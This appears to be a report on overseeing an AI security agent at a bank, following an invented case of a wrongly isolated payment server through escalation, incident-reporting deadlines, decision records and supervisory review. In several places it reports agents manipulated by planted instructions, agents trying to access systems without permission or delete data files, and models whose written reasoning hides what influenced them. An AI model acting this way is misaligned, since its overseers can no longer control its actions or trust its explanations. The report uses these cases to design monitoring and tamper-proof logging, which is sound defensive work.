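An agent's attempt to exceed its permissions warrants a call even if it was blocked. Something, perhaps a planted instruction, led the agent to try, and its next attempt may succeed.

A burst of isolations is harder to interpret, because fast-spreading malware and a faulty rule look the same at first. Suspending the agent is the right response to a faulty rule but would be disastrous if malware were spreading. Checking a few isolated machines by hand usually shows which is the cause. If they all received the same routine update that morning, the rule is probably at fault, and the incident manager can stop further isolations and start reconnecting machines.

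The bank can detect a silent agent more reliably by tracking the alerts it processes than the flags it raises. At 10,000 alerts a day, the agent should process about 35 every five minutes, so five minutes without any almost certainly means a fault. At 110 flags a day, or 4.6 an hour, about 1% of hours will have none if flags arrive at random (e^−4.6 ≈ 0.01). A trigger based on an hour without flags would therefore raise a false alarm roughly every four days.

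When logs disappear, staff can no longer check what the agent did. An intruder would also have good reason to delete them. The bank needs to protect whatever remains, because it will have to explain the agent's actions later.

When a failure recurs, the firm should first report it one level higher than it did the original, so that it reaches someone senior enough to ask across departments whether other systems could fail in a similar way. In October 2011, nearly a year before its large loss, Knight lost almost $7.5 million when one trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate live prices. The SEC found that the firm had fixed that fault without asking whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

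### When security wants a service off and the business wants it on

Suppose the agent has isolated the payment server, and at 02:50 the head of card payments wants it reconnected. The security team refuses because nobody has ruled out an intruder. Both are doing their jobs. Stolen data can't be recovered, whereas reconnecting the server ends the outage. But the outage is certain, and the intruder is only suspected.

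As with the original permission, someone senior to both has to decide, and at night that is the duty executive. If the bank leaves the two to agree, whoever controls the switch wins. Each side gets five minutes to present its evidence, and the executive needs to know:

- what evidence of an intruder exists besides the agent's own score;
- what an intruder on that server could reach;
- what the next 30 minutes of outage will cost;
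- whether a narrower measure, such as blocking one connection, would remove most of the danger.

Independent evidence can quickly change the probability of an attack. In the earlier example, 9% of the agent's alerts were real, so the odds of a real attack were 9 to 91. Suppose an engineer finds an unfamiliar administrator login, and such logins are ten times as common in real attacks as in false alarms. The odds become 90 to 91, or about 50%. Under the example's invented costs, isolating the server was worthwhile when the probability of an attack was above 20%, so it should stay isolated. If the engineer instead finds that the activity matches a scheduled backup, and such matches are 20 times as common in false alarms as in real attacks, the odds fall to 9 to 1,820, or about 0.5%, and the server should be reconnected.

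These ratios will be guesses at three in the morning, but the calculation still shows why the executive should ask what anyone has learned since the alert. Repeating the agent's confidence score adds no information, because the bank has already taken it into account.

Sometimes neither department head can be reached. The duty executive then decides alone, and if neither executive answers within ten minutes, the incident manager applies a default that both heads signed in advance. A reasonable default would be:

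- if a person has confirmed signs of an intruder, the service stays off;
- if the agent's score is the only evidence, the incident manager blocks the suspicious connection and restores the service.

The second default could let a real intruder continue, and at 9% it would do so about one time in eleven. But without it, a service could stay off indefinitely if nobody is there to restore it, turning a short precaution into a long outage. For the same reason, any decision to keep a service off should expire after 30 minutes unless the person who made it renews it.

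### What starts each reporting clock

The reporting periods range from four hours to four business days. They start at different moments, so the shortest doesn't always end first. Some start when a firm detects an incident or becomes aware of it, and others only when the firm determines how serious it is.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) requires firms under DORA to send the initial notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it.

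The FCA's *Operational Incident and Third Party Reporting* (2026) sets out the UK rules that apply from 18 March 2027. A firm must report an incident as soon as practicable once it reasonably believes that the incident meets a reporting threshold. The FCA expects the report within 24 hours of the firm determining that a threshold has been met. Payment service providers, which include banks that process card payments, keep their existing deadline of four hours from first detecting a major incident.

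A joint rule that the three US federal banking agencies adopted in November 2021 requires a bank to notify its main federal supervisor within 36 hours of determining that a "notification incident" has occurred. This broadly means an incident that has materially disrupted the bank's services or is reasonably likely to. New York's Part 500 requires firms to report a cyber security incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. A company with listed shares must also tell investors, on the SEC's Form 8-K, within four business days of determining that a cyber security incident is material, and it may not unreasonably delay that determination.

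The table shows how these rules would apply to the invented case if all of them covered the bank. Staff notice the payment failures at 02:40 on Sunday. At 07:30, the bank classifies the incident as major and, for the purposes of the table, makes every other determination.

| Rule | First report due | Deadline in the case |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | 4 hours after classification as major, and at most 24 hours after awareness | Sunday 11:30 |
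| UK from 18 March 2027, payment service providers | 4 hours after first detection | Sunday 06:40 |
| UK from 18 March 2027, other firms | As soon as practicable; at most 24 hours expected after determining that a threshold is met | Monday 07:30 |
| US federal banking rule | 36 hours after determination | Monday 19:30 |
| New York Part 500 | 72 hours after determination | Wednesday 07:30 |
| SEC Form 8-K | 4 business days after determining materiality | Thursday, if there is no public holiday |

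The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 sets further American deadlines. Once a final rule takes effect, firms will have to report a covered incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. Until then, reporting under the Act is voluntary. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) proposed a rule in April 2024, missed Congress's October 2025 deadline for the final version, and moved its target to May 2026. A firm should check whether CISA has issued the final rule and when it takes effect before adding these deadlines to its plan.

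Some American rules might not cover a mistaken isolation. The federal banking rule isn't limited to attacks, and the agencies' examples include a failed system change that causes widespread outages. But another example is an attack that blocks customers' access for more than four hours, so a 75-minute outage in the middle of the night may be too short to qualify. New York's definition is based on an act or attempt to gain unauthorised access to a system, or to disrupt or misuse it, which is a poor fit for a mistake by the bank's own authorised tool. The SEC's definition requires an "unauthorized occurrence", which the SEC has said can include accidents, but investors would probably not consider this outage material. Banking trade groups asked the SEC in May 2025 to withdraw the Form 8-K requirement, so listed firms should confirm its current status.

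### The bank's DORA deadline

The bank had to send its initial notification by 11:30 on Sunday, four hours after it classified the incident. When a deadline falls on a weekend, some financial firms may wait until noon on the next working day, but the European Commission doesn't let banks do this for the initial and intermediate reports. If the bank used the full four hours, its intermediate report would be due 72 hours later, at 11:30 on Wednesday. The final report, with the root cause and the costs, would be due within a month of the latest intermediate report. A firm that can't meet a deadline must tell the authority beforehand and explain why.

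Whether the outage counted as major was less obvious than the 07:30 entry suggests. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), an incident is major if it affects a critical service and either involves malicious access that may lead to data losses or meets at least two other thresholds. Card payments are clearly a critical service for a bank. The other thresholds give mixed results:

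- **Downtime.** The threshold is more than two hours, and 75 minutes falls short.
- **Transactions.** The threshold is more than 10% of the daily average. Seventy-five minutes is about 5% of a day, and fewer people pay by card at night.
- **Clients.** The threshold is more than 10% of those using the service, or more than 100,000. The text counts clients who "were unable to make use of the service", which could include every cardholder, even those asleep.
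- **Cost.** The threshold is €100,000. The earlier estimate of £500,000 exceeds it, provided that enough of the sum consists of losses that the regulation counts, such as compensation and lost revenue.

The client and cost thresholds together make the incident major. If the bank counted only customers who had tried to pay, the incident would have to meet another threshold, such as press coverage or repeated complaints, to be major. Staff can't settle such questions quickly without figures for normal night-time payments and a method for estimating costs, so the bank should have both ready and name the person who classifies incidents.

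The classification would have been clearer if the intruder had been real. Successful malicious access to a critical system makes an incident major, without a second threshold being met, if the access could lead to data losses. Staff had reason to start drafting the notification while they still suspected an attack. The bank loses little by reporting early, since it can later tell the authority that it has reclassified the incident as non-major.

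Repeated mistakes by a security tool can add up to a major incident. Incidents with the same apparent root cause count as one major incident if they occur at least twice within six months and together meet the criteria. For example, if the same faulty rule caused two isolations of 75 minutes each, the combined downtime would be 150 minutes. Most firms must check for such patterns every month.

### Whether a firm is aware when only its software knows

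Between 02:15 and 02:40, the agent had a record of isolating the payment server, but no employee knew that card payments had stopped. Neither delegated regulation defines when a firm becomes "aware".

The classification rules suggest that a machine's record of an incident doesn't by itself make the firm aware of it. For measuring an incident's duration, they distinguish between the moment a log records the incident, the moment of detection and the moment the firm becomes aware that it began earlier. On this reading, the bank became aware at 02:40.

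However, besides keeping a log, the agent had acted under the bank's permission and sent a request to an employee's phone. A supervisor is unlikely to accept that an unread message never counts as awareness, because a bank that left its night desk empty would then get a later deadline than one that staffed it. EU data protection authorities have faced the same problem with the GDPR's 72-hour deadline for reporting breaches of personal data. In their guidelines, they treat a firm as aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred, but they also expect it to have measures in place to find out promptly.

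The information available to the software also matters. The 02:10 request was about a suspected attack that wasn't real, so it can't have made the bank aware of a payment outage. At 02:15, the agent had isolated a server, but it may have had no data on whether payments still worked. The argument that the bank was aware earlier is much stronger if a payment monitoring tool had raised an alarm at 02:16 that nobody read.

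Under DORA, the time at which the firm became aware of the incident rarely changes the reporting deadline. The 24-hour limit would fall at 02:15 or 02:40 on Monday, both long after 11:30 on Sunday. The time of awareness matters only if the firm classifies the incident as major between 20 and 24 hours later. Before that window, the limit of four hours from classification comes first, and after it the European Commission still allows four hours from classification. A firm that discovers on Monday that its agent stopped a service on Friday will probably find it harder to explain its monitoring than to meet the reporting deadline.

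The British four-hour rule is much more sensitive to this because the four hours run from first detection, which software routinely performs. The bank's deadline could be as early as 06:15 if an automated alarm counts as detection, and is 06:40 if a person has to detect the incident. The bank did not classify the incident until 07:30, so it would have missed either deadline.

The bank could argue that it did not detect a *major* incident until it had grounds to think the incident was major, which would move the deadline to 11:30. The rule's wording allows this reading, since it refers to first detecting "a major operational or security incident". But elsewhere in the same document the FCA describes the period as four hours from first detecting an incident, without "major". It is therefore safer to count from the first alarm and to require a decision on reporting within, say, two hours.

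The firm might decide not to report the incident. The UK thresholds cover risks of intolerable harm to consumers and risks to firms' soundness, market stability, market integrity or confidence in the financial system. The FCA declined to set numbers for them. A 75-minute stop early on a Sunday may well fall below all of these thresholds. A firm can't use its internal severity rating alone to decide whether an incident is reportable, although the FCA notes that involving senior managers or starting crisis procedures could indicate that it is. Someone should therefore check the incident against the thresholds when it reaches step 4 of the escalation path.

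The FCA's guidance allows a payment provider to wait to report an incident if it knows that the electronic reporting system is closed when it first detects the incident. By default, the system operates during the FCA's normal hours, so staff should know those hours in advance.

### Near misses and the FCA's October statement

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. If the analyst had refused the agent's request at 02:12, the bank would have had a near miss instead of an outage.

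The FCA excludes near misses from the incident reporting rules that start in March 2027. During consultation, firms asked it to make this exclusion explicit, and it replied that the rules apply to incidents that have happened, so "Firms do not have to report near-misses". The regulator appeared to change direction in October 2026 with *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026), a speech by Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer. Legal 500 reports that the FCA confirmed its existing rules on major incidents "will extend" to significant AI failures and near misses, while The Paypers reports that firms' incident reporting "must extend" to them. Legal 500 also quotes Rusu as saying that "near-miss reporting for agentic AI is becoming a national security priority" as well as a regulatory one.

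The first version describes a future change, while the second sounds like a duty that firms already have. Neither changes the rulebook. The FCA's board made the March 2027 rules through a legal instrument in February 2026, after a consultation, and a speech can't amend that instrument. The examples of good practice that the FCA published with it can't either. National Law Review reports that the FCA does not propose new rules.

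The older arrangements, including the four-hour deadline for payment providers, remain in force until 18 March 2027. Firms have no duty to file an incident report for an AI near miss, either now or under the rules already made for 2027, unless the FCA amends those rules.

Firms may still have to tell the FCA about a near miss in another way. Principle 11 of its rulebook requires firms to disclose "anything relating to the firm of which that regulator would reasonably expect notice". In March, the FCA reminded firms to consider whether they need to raise near misses through existing channels, such as their supervisor. The October speech makes it harder to argue that the FCA would not expect notice of a serious AI near miss, so it may have widened what firms should disclose under Principle 11, even though the wording hasn't changed. Some firms aren't subject to Principle 11, but the FCA encourages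 them to report relevant matters too.

If the bank in the earlier base-rate example reported every refused request, it would send the FCA about 100 near misses a day, which would be useless. The word "significant" in the accounts of the speech has to exclude nearly all of them, but the FCA hasn't defined it. A sensible test is whether the normal controls had already failed. An analyst who refuses a mistaken request is doing what the bank planned, so the bank needn't report it. But if an agent tries to isolate every payment server at once, and only a cap that an engineer happened to set the week before stops it, the bank should call its supervisor, particularly if other banks use the same product.

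## Explaining an automated decision to a supervisor

An incident report gives the supervisor the times, the effects and a first account of the cause. An examiner who visits the bank three months later will ask harder questions. By then the on-call analyst may have changed jobs and the supplier may have replaced the model, so the bank can explain only the parts of the decision that it recorded at the time or can still test.

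### Three meanings of "why"

An examiner who asks why software isolated a payment server may want to know:

- **what happened**: which machine lost its connection, when, on what evidence, and who knew;
- **why the system acted as it did**: what in the logs, the instructions or the model led to isolation instead of some other step;
- **why the firm allowed it**: who gave the software this power, and what that person knew about its mistakes.

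With a playbook, the bank can answer all of these questions from documents, because the rule that triggered the isolation is also the reason for it. With an agent, the cause is much harder to establish, because a large language model produces its output through calculations on billions of numbers, and even its developer can trace only small parts of that process. The bank can still establish from its records what happened and when, who signed the permission, and why the bank allowed the action, even if nobody can fully explain the model.

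In its June draft, the FSB distinguishes explainability from transparency. Explainability is the extent to which people can understand how a system turns inputs into outputs, while transparency is the extent to which the right people receive appropriate information about the system. A bank could give an examiner every document it has about an agent and still be unable to explain a particular action. The draft treats explainability as a means to ends such as accountability and compliance with the law.

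The bank still needs to know why the agent treated a backup as an attack. Otherwise, it can't tell whether an exception for that backup will prevent the next mistake.

### What the decision record contains

The decision record is the stored evidence of what the system saw, recommended and did, under whose authority, and who reviewed it. The ownership record covers a whole class of actions, while each decision record covers one action. For the isolation in the invented case, it might look like this:

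| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Inputs** | Server logs from 01:52 to 02:10, in which a contractor's account copied 41,000 files to an unfamiliar machine. Exact copy stored. |
| **Model and configuration** | Supplier's model 4.2 and the bank's configuration 31, both unchanged since 3 March |
| **Instructions** | Version 12 of the agent's standing instructions, and the text of the alert |
| **Score** | Stated confidence of 60% |
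| **Tools called** | Log search (three times), list of servers, approval request, isolation command |
| **Action** | Isolated one payment server at 02:15 |
| **Authority relied on** | Ruth Calder's permission of 3 March, including the five-minute timeout rule |
| **Reviewer** | On-call analyst. Request reached his phone at 02:10. No answer. |
| **Time taken** | No review. Five minutes from request to action. |
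| **Outcome** | False positive, caused by a contractor's backup. Card payments stopped for 75 minutes. |
| **Reversal** | An engineer reconnected the server at 03:30 |

The firm needs to keep an exact copy of the agent's inputs because the log platform's contents change as late entries arrive and old ones expire. The agent may also have read only part of what the platform held. Without the copy, investigators may find a clue in the logs and wrongly assume that the agent had it.

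A product name doesn't reliably identify the model, since a supplier can change the model and keep the name. For generative AI and agents, the FSB draft suggests recording the versions of the instructions and the model's settings, and using version control so that staff can return to an earlier configuration. Where the supplier controls these, the draft suggests a contract that secures timely information about them. It also describes banks whose inventories list each agent's tools, components and limits. If the decision record gives the version numbers used in the inventory, an examiner can look up what the agent was able to do when it made the decision.

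Recording "no answer" is more useful than leaving the field blank, because a blank could mean that the analyst ignored the request, that it never reached him, or that the software failed to log his reply.

Staff have to add the outcome later, after investigating, and busy teams tend to skip this step.

The bank can afford to keep full records of every action and request. The triage tool in the earlier example raises about 110 flags a day, or roughly 40,000 a year. At 2 megabytes each, their records would fill 80 gigabytes, less than the storage of an ordinary laptop. The other 9,890 alerts a day, which the tool closes as harmless, are a harder case. Closing an alert is also a decision, and a wrong one lets an attack continue. The bank could check these decisions at a reasonable cost by keeping a short entry for each and full inputs for a random sample.

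### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case study from the FSB's final report, in which a large life insurer found during testing that its AI agents were vulnerable to manipulation and could try to access systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files. An agent might also damage its own record without being manipulated, for example while clearing space on a full disk.

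The simplest protection is to give the agent no access to the log. The surrounding software passes on the agent's requests and commands, so it can log each one in storage that the agent's accounts can't reach. That storage should block any change or deletion before a set date. A team other than the one running the agent should administer the storage, because an engineer whose setting caused an outage has a motive to alter the log.

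The bank can also make alterations detectable with a hash function, which turns a record of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing a single character in the record gives a completely different fingerprint. Each new fingerprint covers the previous one as well:

fingerprint *n* = H(record *n*, fingerprint *n* − 1)

If somebody edits record 500, its contents no longer match its fingerprint. Recalculating that fingerprint breaks the match at record 501, and so on to the end of the chain. A person who controls the whole store could recalculate every fingerprint, so the bank should send the latest fingerprint every hour to a system run by another department, such as internal audit.

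The chain can't show that an entry was accurate when the software wrote it, or that the software wrote an entry for every decision. The bank needs a second source to check this. The endpoint tool keeps its own log of the machines it isolates, and if that log lists 14 isolations in a week but the bank has only 13 matching decision records, one record is missing.

The EU's technical standards under DORA require firms to protect logs against tampering and deletion, detect logging failures, and synchronise their clocks. If the agent's clock and the phone system's clock differ by three minutes, the bank can't prove that the analyst had five minutes to answer.

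#### How long to keep it

A decision record often contains personal data, such as an employee's file activity or a customer's payments. The GDPR doesn't let a firm keep this data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires, but New York's Part 500 requires firms to keep audit trails for detecting and responding to cybersecurity events for at least three years. A bank may break New York's rule if it deletes everything after 90 days, but it will struggle to justify keeping everything forever under the GDPR.

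It helps to store the decision record separately from the raw inputs. The record can use staff numbers instead of names and leave out the content of messages, which makes it easier to justify keeping it for, say, five years. The bank can delete the raw inputs sooner where the law allows, except those for any action under investigation. It can't rerun the agent on deleted inputs, so it should keep them long enough to cover a late complaint or a routine examination.

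Staff can delete personal data without breaking the chain of fingerprints if the chain includes a fingerprint of the raw inputs and the inputs are stored elsewhere. For short items such as account numbers, the software should add a long random value before it calculates the fingerprint. Otherwise, somebody could try every possible account number until one matched. When staff delete the data, they should delete the random value too.

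### Why an agent's written reasons are not proof

An engineer who asks an AI agent why it isolated a server might receive a clear paragraph citing an unfamiliar destination and a large volume of files. The model generates that paragraph from the question and whatever logs it can see, rather than retrieving a stored record of the calculation that led to the action.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced the internal steps a Claude model used to add 36 and 59 and compared them with the model's own explanation. One set of steps estimated the answer while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the 1.

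Many models also write out reasoning before they act, but this reasoning can omit what influenced their decision. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length did not indicate completeness.

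These figures may overstate the problem for a security agent. A model can use a simple hint without writing anything down, but tracing an intruder across several machines takes many steps. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, repeated the experiment in August 2025 with hints that models had to work through in writing, and found that their reasoning nearly always revealed the hint. Developers have since replaced the models used in both experiments. Written reasoning is therefore probably more reliable about a long investigation than about a quick judgement, such as whether a pattern "looks like" data theft. The confidence score for a backup job may depend on a quick judgement of this kind.

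People also give wrong reasons for what they do. In a 1977 review, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described experiments in which people confidently explained their choices but left out the factor that had influenced them. A bank that accepts an analyst's explanation has no obvious reason to reject an agent's without checking it. The bank should check both, and the agent's is easier to check because the bank can rerun the agent on the same alert as often as it likes.

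The FSB draft suggests that firms may log a model's written reasoning to help explain its outputs. This is worth doing because the text can help investigators decide where to look. If it refers to an instruction in a file name, they may have found an attempt to manipulate the agent, though they can't rule one out if there is no such reference. Some suppliers provide only a summary of the reasoning, which is an even less direct record of the model's calculation, so firms should record which version they have logged.

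### Tests that show more

#### Replay

In a replay, staff run the agent again with the stored inputs, instructions and settings, but with its commands disabled. Its searches have to return the stored results from the original run, because the live logs have changed since then. If the agent makes a search it didn't make the first time, there is no stored result, and staff have to note where the replay departs from the original.

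An agent may respond differently to identical inputs, so one replay shows little about how it usually behaves. The FSB draft lists the stability of an agent's responses among the things firms should assess. If the agent requests isolation of the server in 18 of 20 replays, the true rate is probably between 68% and 99%, so the original request was typical of this agent. If it makes the request in only one of the 20, the bank has to explain a rare event that a short trial could easily have missed.

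Replaying a decision requires the model that made it. Once the supplier has withdrawn that model, the bank can learn only how the new version behaves, so it should run the replays within days of an incident.

#### Changed inputs

Replaying a decision shows whether the agent would make it again, but not which evidence mattered. To find that out, staff change one item of evidence at a time, replay the decision, and count how often it changes.

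| Version of the alert | Isolation requested in 20 runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 18 | 68% to 99% |
| The files go to the bank's usual backup machine | 17 | 62% to 97% |
| The same activity takes place at 14:00 | 4 | 6% to 44% |

The agent cited the unfamiliar destination in its paragraph on Monday. In these invented results, the hour made a large difference and the destination made little or none. An exception for the contractor's backup machine would therefore have left the bank exposed to the same mistake with any other job that runs at night.

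This method can also mislead staff. If either of two clues is enough to trigger a request, removing one at a time changes nothing, and staff might conclude that neither matters. They should also remove clues in pairs. Editing the log can introduce contradictions, such as a daytime copy by an account that works only at night, and the agent may react to those.

The EU's Court of Justice has suggested something similar for explanations to customers. In February 2025 it ruled on a case in which a phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court thought it might be enough to tell the customer how far changes in their personal data would have altered the result.

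#### Error rates on similar alerts

An examiner may care less about what caused one request than about how often such requests are wrong. Only 9% of the bank's past alerts with a similar score were real attacks, which is a reason against isolating the payment server automatically, regardless of how the model produced this request.

Choosing which alerts count as similar takes care. A bank that looked only at large night-time copies might find that one in 40 was real. Those alerts are closer to the case, but with so few of them the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 13%. The bank should report both figures and explain how it chose the groups, since it could otherwise pick whichever group made the agent look best.

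### What supervisors ask

#### The FCA's September 2026 review

The FCA's review of how frontier AI may affect firms' cyber resilience is the closest thing to a published list of questions. It mainly covers AI that searches for vulnerabilities in a firm's own systems. The review summarises what firms told the FCA, particularly to help small and medium-sized firms learn from others, and introduces no new rules, guidance or expectations.

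The FCA suggests that firms consider:

- who owns decisions about the use of frontier AI in cyber resilience;
- whether people with cyber, technology and business experience assess the model's outputs;
- whether staff can escalate important findings and risks;
- whether the firm can tell technically plausible outputs from findings that are genuinely exploitable.

These questions also work well for containment. The last one becomes whether the bank can distinguish activity that resembles an attack from evidence of an intruder, which the bank in the invented case failed to do. The review sets no expectations, so four good answers don't prove compliance. But an examiner could ask the same questions, and the answers take little time to prepare.

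The FCA also writes that firms may need to distinguish more speculative scenarios from observed risks and evidence gathered on their own systems. A bank defending automatic isolation should say which it is relying on. For example, "attackers can move within seconds" describes what has happened elsewhere, while "this agent was right in 34 of 40 cases on our network" is the bank's own evidence.

#### The FSB on explainability and documentation

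Two of the 12 practices in the FSB's final report of October 2026 directly concern explanations. DIGIT reports that firms should cover AI risks in their existing risk management, with appropriate documentation, assessments and records of AI use. According to InfoCom, they should also understand how AI systems differ in explainability and, where appropriate and feasible, choose more explainable ones or consider compensating controls. They should adapt the information they give to suit each audience.

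The FSB's June draft gives examples of compensating controls, including stricter limits on use, a second model for comparison, more testing and closer human oversight. If these can't bring the risk within the firm's risk appetite, the draft suggests considering a more explainable system, or one without AI, even if it performs worse. It also says that better predictions may justify a less explainable model for some fraud detection.

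By the same reasoning, a bank could accept unexplained decisions from its security agent about laptops but not about the payment server.

Supervisors may eventually test such explanations themselves. The FSB draft describes Project Noor, in which the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements is working with the FCA and the central banks of Hong Kong and Saudi Arabia on prototype tools. The tools should let supervisors see which factors influenced a model's decision and how sensitive that decision is to change.

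#### US model risk guidance

American banks documented their models according to SR 11-7, a 2011 Federal Reserve guidance letter, until the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it on 17 April 2026 (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering, so a bank's fraud team may be relying on outdated documents too.

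The OCC's bulletin doesn't mention security tools, so a bank has to apply the general definition of a model. That definition covers complex quantitative methods that use statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The guidance excludes deterministic rule-based software with no such theory behind it. It also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing fast. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* interprets the guidance as still covering other kinds of AI.

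| Security tool | Does the 2026 guidance cover it? |
|---|---|
| Playbook with fixed conditions | No, because it follows deterministic rules |
| Statistical detector that scores unusual logins | Probably, because it produces a quantitative estimate from data |
| Language model that sorts or summarises alerts | No, because it is generative AI |
| Agent that chooses and carries out containment | No, because it is agentic AI |

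A single product may contain several of these. If a statistical detector passes its score to an agent, the guidance probably covers the score but not the agent's decision to act on it.

Even where the guidance applies, the OCC says that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". The OCC expects the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance excludes AI agents, but examiners can still review them, because the agencies can act against a bank that breaks a law or operates unsafely. The exclusion does leave American banks without an agreed template for documenting an agent. The agencies said in April that they planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agents.

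Meanwhile, a bank can use the parts of the guidance that suit an agent. The guidance discusses checking whether a model is conceptually sound and comparing its results with actual outcomes. Conceptual soundness is difficult to check in a language model, but a bank that records outcomes can make the comparison. It should be wary of a supplier that advertises an agent as "SR 11-7 compliant", because that guidance has been replaced and the new guidance excludes agents.

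### The payment server under examination

Suppose an examiner visits the bank three months after the outage. She might ask these six questions:

| Question | Record that answers it | What a poorly prepared bank would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do, and when did staff know? | Decision record, the endpoint tool's log and the payment monitoring log | Times taken from memory, or clocks that disagree |
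| Who allowed it to isolate a payment server if nobody answered? | Ownership record with Calder's signature | An engineer who accepted the supplier's default setting |
| What showed that the 60% was reliable? | Past alerts grouped by stated confidence, with outcomes | A supplier's assurance and no figures of its own |
| Why did the agent treat a backup as an attack? | Stored inputs, replays and changed-input tests | A paragraph that the agent wrote afterwards |
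| Could human review have changed the outcome? | Staff rota, phone log, the analyst's written powers and seeded-test results | A log that shows only "request sent" |
| What prevents a repeat? | The new timeout rule, its approval and its test results | An exception for one contractor's backup |

Even with good records, some answers will be uncomfortable. On the third question, the bank has to admit that Calder relied on the supplier's January test report, although she would have seen the problem if she had checked the figures in the bank's own alert history. But the bank's records show which other permissions rest on the same report, so it can suspend those too without having to search for them.

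On the fourth question, the bank should state the limits of what it knows. It could answer that it doesn't know which calculation inside the model produced the request, but that the agent made the same request in 18 of 20 replays, and in only four when the copying took place in the afternoon. The examiner learns more from this answer than from a confident story, and she can ask to see the runs.

The fifth answer depends on details that firms rarely record. The phone log shows that the request arrived, but the rota lists no deputy, so nobody else could refuse it when one man didn't answer. Even if he had answered, he would have needed the power to refuse and a way to reach the contractor. Tests seeded with wrong recommendations would show how often analysts in his position catch them.

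The bank can answer the last question with "evidence of closure", a term the FCA's review applies to the repair of vulnerabilities. A new written rule is weak evidence, but the bank can also replay the alert on a test copy of the system in front of the examiner, leave the approval request unanswered for five minutes, and show her whether the software blocks the one suspicious connection while card payments continue.
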